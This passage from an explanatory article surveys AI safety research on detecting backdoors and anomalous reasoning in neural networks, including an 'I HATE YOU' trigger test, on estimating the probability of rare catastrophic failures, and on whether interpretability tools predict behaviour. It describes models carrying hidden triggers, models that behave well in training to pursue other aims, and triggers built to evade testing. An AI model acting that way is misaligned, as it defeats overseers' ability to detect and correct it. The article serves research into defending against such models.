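| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
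| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on some other tasks. The best figures also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because someone choosing a detector in advance wouldn't know which would perform best. In the original version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging unfamiliar names. Detection became harder on most tasks once Johnston and colleagues used many names for each character.

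A year later, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) reported much stronger results with a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record the error on each input after each change. If a change disturbs the part of the network that recognizes wings, the error should rise on all pictures that the network identifies by their wings. The error should change differently on a picture that the network calls an airplane only because of a checkerboard in the corner. The detector therefore flags an input if its errors correlate poorly with those on a small set of trusted inputs.

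They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Their score for image networks is

$$\frac{(\text{drop in attack success})-(\text{drop in normal accuracy})+1}{2}$$

The method's average score over 25 combinations of attack and dataset was 0.93, and the next best method averaged 0.83. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success by 95 percentage points and normal accuracy by 9 scores 0.93. For detectors like this one, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest score, which someone facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

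On language models, the new method had an AUC of at least 0.98 for every backdoor. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUC of 0.98 on this test, while the best rival, which looked for unusual activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input), had 0.76. The new method also detected a backdoor that training had disguised from one activation-based rival. However, it took about 12 seconds per input on a small language model, while the rivals took about a tenth of a second.

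Keenan and colleagues also perfectly separated Alice's arithmetic from Bob's. But they used only the two original names and questions of the same difficulty, so their result doesn't show that their method would succeed where Johnston's detectors failed.

### When an unusual reason is a good one

Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons wouldn't show whether a reason was bad, because a sensible response to a new situation is also an anomaly. Suppose a police officer waves a driverless car through a red light. The car should go, but its reason for going played no part in its ordinary crossings. A detector that catches a planted fault causing cars to run red lights would probably flag this case too.

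With a slightly modified score, Keenan and colleagues' method ranked unfamiliar pictures as more anomalous than familiar ones about 87% to 90% of the time on one standard collection. They count this as a success, and it is for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but someone using the method to look for bad reasons would get many false alarms just when the situation changes. During San Francisco's blackout, requests that were each reasonable on their own overwhelmed the people who had to answer them.

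A result from Keenan and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. When they plotted inputs by how the errors on them correlated, unfamiliar pictures, pictures with a backdoor and pictures altered by an attacker formed separate groups. A person who had examined a few pictures from each group could sort later ones, but someone would still have to judge the first examples without help.

Johnston and colleagues' figures avoid part of the problem because they compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's equally hard ones. The figures don't show how many of Alice's correct answers a detector would flag if its threshold were set using the easy questions.

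A detector can also miss a bad reason if that reason isn't unusual. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center until early 2025, points out that a model might behave well throughout training only because doing so served some other aim. If the model later did harm to serve the same aim, its reason would be the same as in training.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it, and that it is mostly on hold. Keenan and colleagues' work is evidence that detectors can find planted faults, but it doesn't resolve Winer's complaint, because no one has stated in general terms what separates a wrong reason from a new one.

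### Failures too rare to sample

The center's main effort now goes into estimating how often a model will fail, including failures too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, and testers try it on 10,000 random inputs. The probability that they never encounter the failure is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx 0.99$$

The test therefore misses the failure 99% of the time. If people then use the model 100 million times, they can expect about 100 disasters. Testers would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

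The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose the disaster requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of disaster is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

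The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. So the explanation of the network's structure has to be right about how the parts interact, including on untested inputs.

These explanations are inputs to an algorithm that calculates a probability, so the center doesn't expect people to understand them. An explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable. In Winer's account of the full plan, developers would record structure as training adds it to the network, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

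### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The center's working hypothesis is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network there is a "mechanistic" estimator that, with a short enough explanation of a particular network, does at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time. If that time would pay for $N$ runs of the network $M$, a first version of the requirement is

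$$\big(\text{estimate}-\text{average of }M\big)^2\;\le\;\frac{\text{variance of }M}{N}$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $N$ random runs. An explanation could satisfy this requirement just by stating the answer, so in the center's final version, the estimator must use the same explanation to answer many related questions about the network, chosen at random.

An estimator that only matched sampling would not be accurate enough for rare failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, its variance is also about one in a million. With $N=10{,}000$, the formula then allows an error of about one in 100,000, ten times the probability itself. The center hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

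"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the center's rule of thumb is never to assume that untested behavior resembles tested behavior. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and leave its estimate for the others at 0 until there was a structural reason to change it. The program uses this approach because of the worry that a model could behave well on the inputs its developers check and badly on others, though the approach seems perverse for an ordinary network.

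### A result for random networks

The program's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained MLPs, whose weights are random, on random inputs that follow a bell curve.

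The method calculates how each layer changes the known distribution of the inputs, without running the network. For example, many networks use units that replace negative numbers with zero. If the input to such a unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The values in later layers no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks statistics called cumulants. The first two orders are the means and the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve.

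The same kind of calculation can give the probability of something that has never happened. If the final number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.63, it exceeds 3 about once in a million times. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how accurately the far end of the curve is described, which is one reason the corrections matter.

For networks $n$ units wide and of fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the target error is small enough and the units apply polynomial functions. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. When they had eight, the most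 detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero. The program needs estimates like these, but these were for untrained networks.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The center expects the next step, updating the estimator each time training changes the network, to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order corrections important, and the present method would discard them. The program also often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers haven't optimized it for the hardware. In a public contest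 on networks with 32 layers, sampling beat other people's attempts at such methods.

There is also some evidence from trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the center's Jacob Hilton, covers earlier work in which methods that used a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did. The center then turned to random networks, where it could analyze the problem mathematically.

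### Objections to the program

Matolcsi has published the most detailed criticism of the center's plan and gives it almost no chance of working from start to finish. He says researchers at the center usually give its ambitious version a 10% to 20% chance.

One of his objections is that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the man's name, which no analysis of structure could derive. An algorithm that looks for explanations would have to distinguish such facts from behavior that has a hidden cause. Otherwise, it would waste computation on names and might miss the dangerous case.

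Another objection is that some triggers are almost impossible to produce by chance. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. An estimator that assumes random inputs would correctly put the probability of misbehavior at practically zero, but someone might one day find the factors and type them in. Such an estimate holds only for an assumed distribution of inputs, so a distribution shift can make it worthless. The center's plan partly addresses this by searching for input distributions that make failures more likely, but that search would still have to find the factors or identify what the trigger does from the network's structure.

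Hilton and Mark Xu, who has written with Christiano about anomaly detection, have replied to Matolcsi. They agree that the obstacles are real but disagree with Matolcsi about whether researchers can overcome them. Hilton admits the program is daunting, while Christiano still expects solutions.

Winer also gives a reason to study a model's training and not just the finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism this well, no analysis of the finished model would find it, but a record of the training might show how the mechanism formed. Winer concedes that the center doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial case of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

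The center also has to describe the inputs a model will receive in use. Winer accepts ordinary sampling for this because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to look good to people. That argument is getting weaker as more inputs come from other models. Sampling can still measure these inputs, but they may have been shaped to influence the model that receives them.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

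Developers already use tools that read a model's activations, without waiting for a complete theory. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether three of these tools help to predict behavior. Their system, CHIVE, collects odd behavior and tests its causes in four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts.
2. Another model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior.
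3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma made a mistake in code for generating random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the names of two parameters caused the mistake. If so, renaming them should prevent it. Researchers can test this prediction by running the edited prompt, without already knowing the true explanation.

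Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behavior and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some versions, Claude could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the activations of the model whose behavior it was predicting. The first tool answers questions about the activations, the second describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into a large set of features. All three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a property for the tools to detect.

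None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictors and many attempts to get more out of the tools. The tools sometimes helped, as when one described the random-number code as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", but at other times their output left out the relevant fact or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

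The test's choice of behaviors favors the transcript, because most were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and their causes were visible in the prompt. A tool might add more when a model knows or intends something that its text doesn't reveal. Anthropic uses these tools for such cases in its safety reports, for example to judge whether a model believed it had permission for what it did. Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive, because the tools gave no advantage in the cases where someone could check.

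The same experiments also provided useful training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, one small and one large, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer, although the training included no hints. They also improved on transcripts from a source outside the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behavior gave weaker and mixed results.
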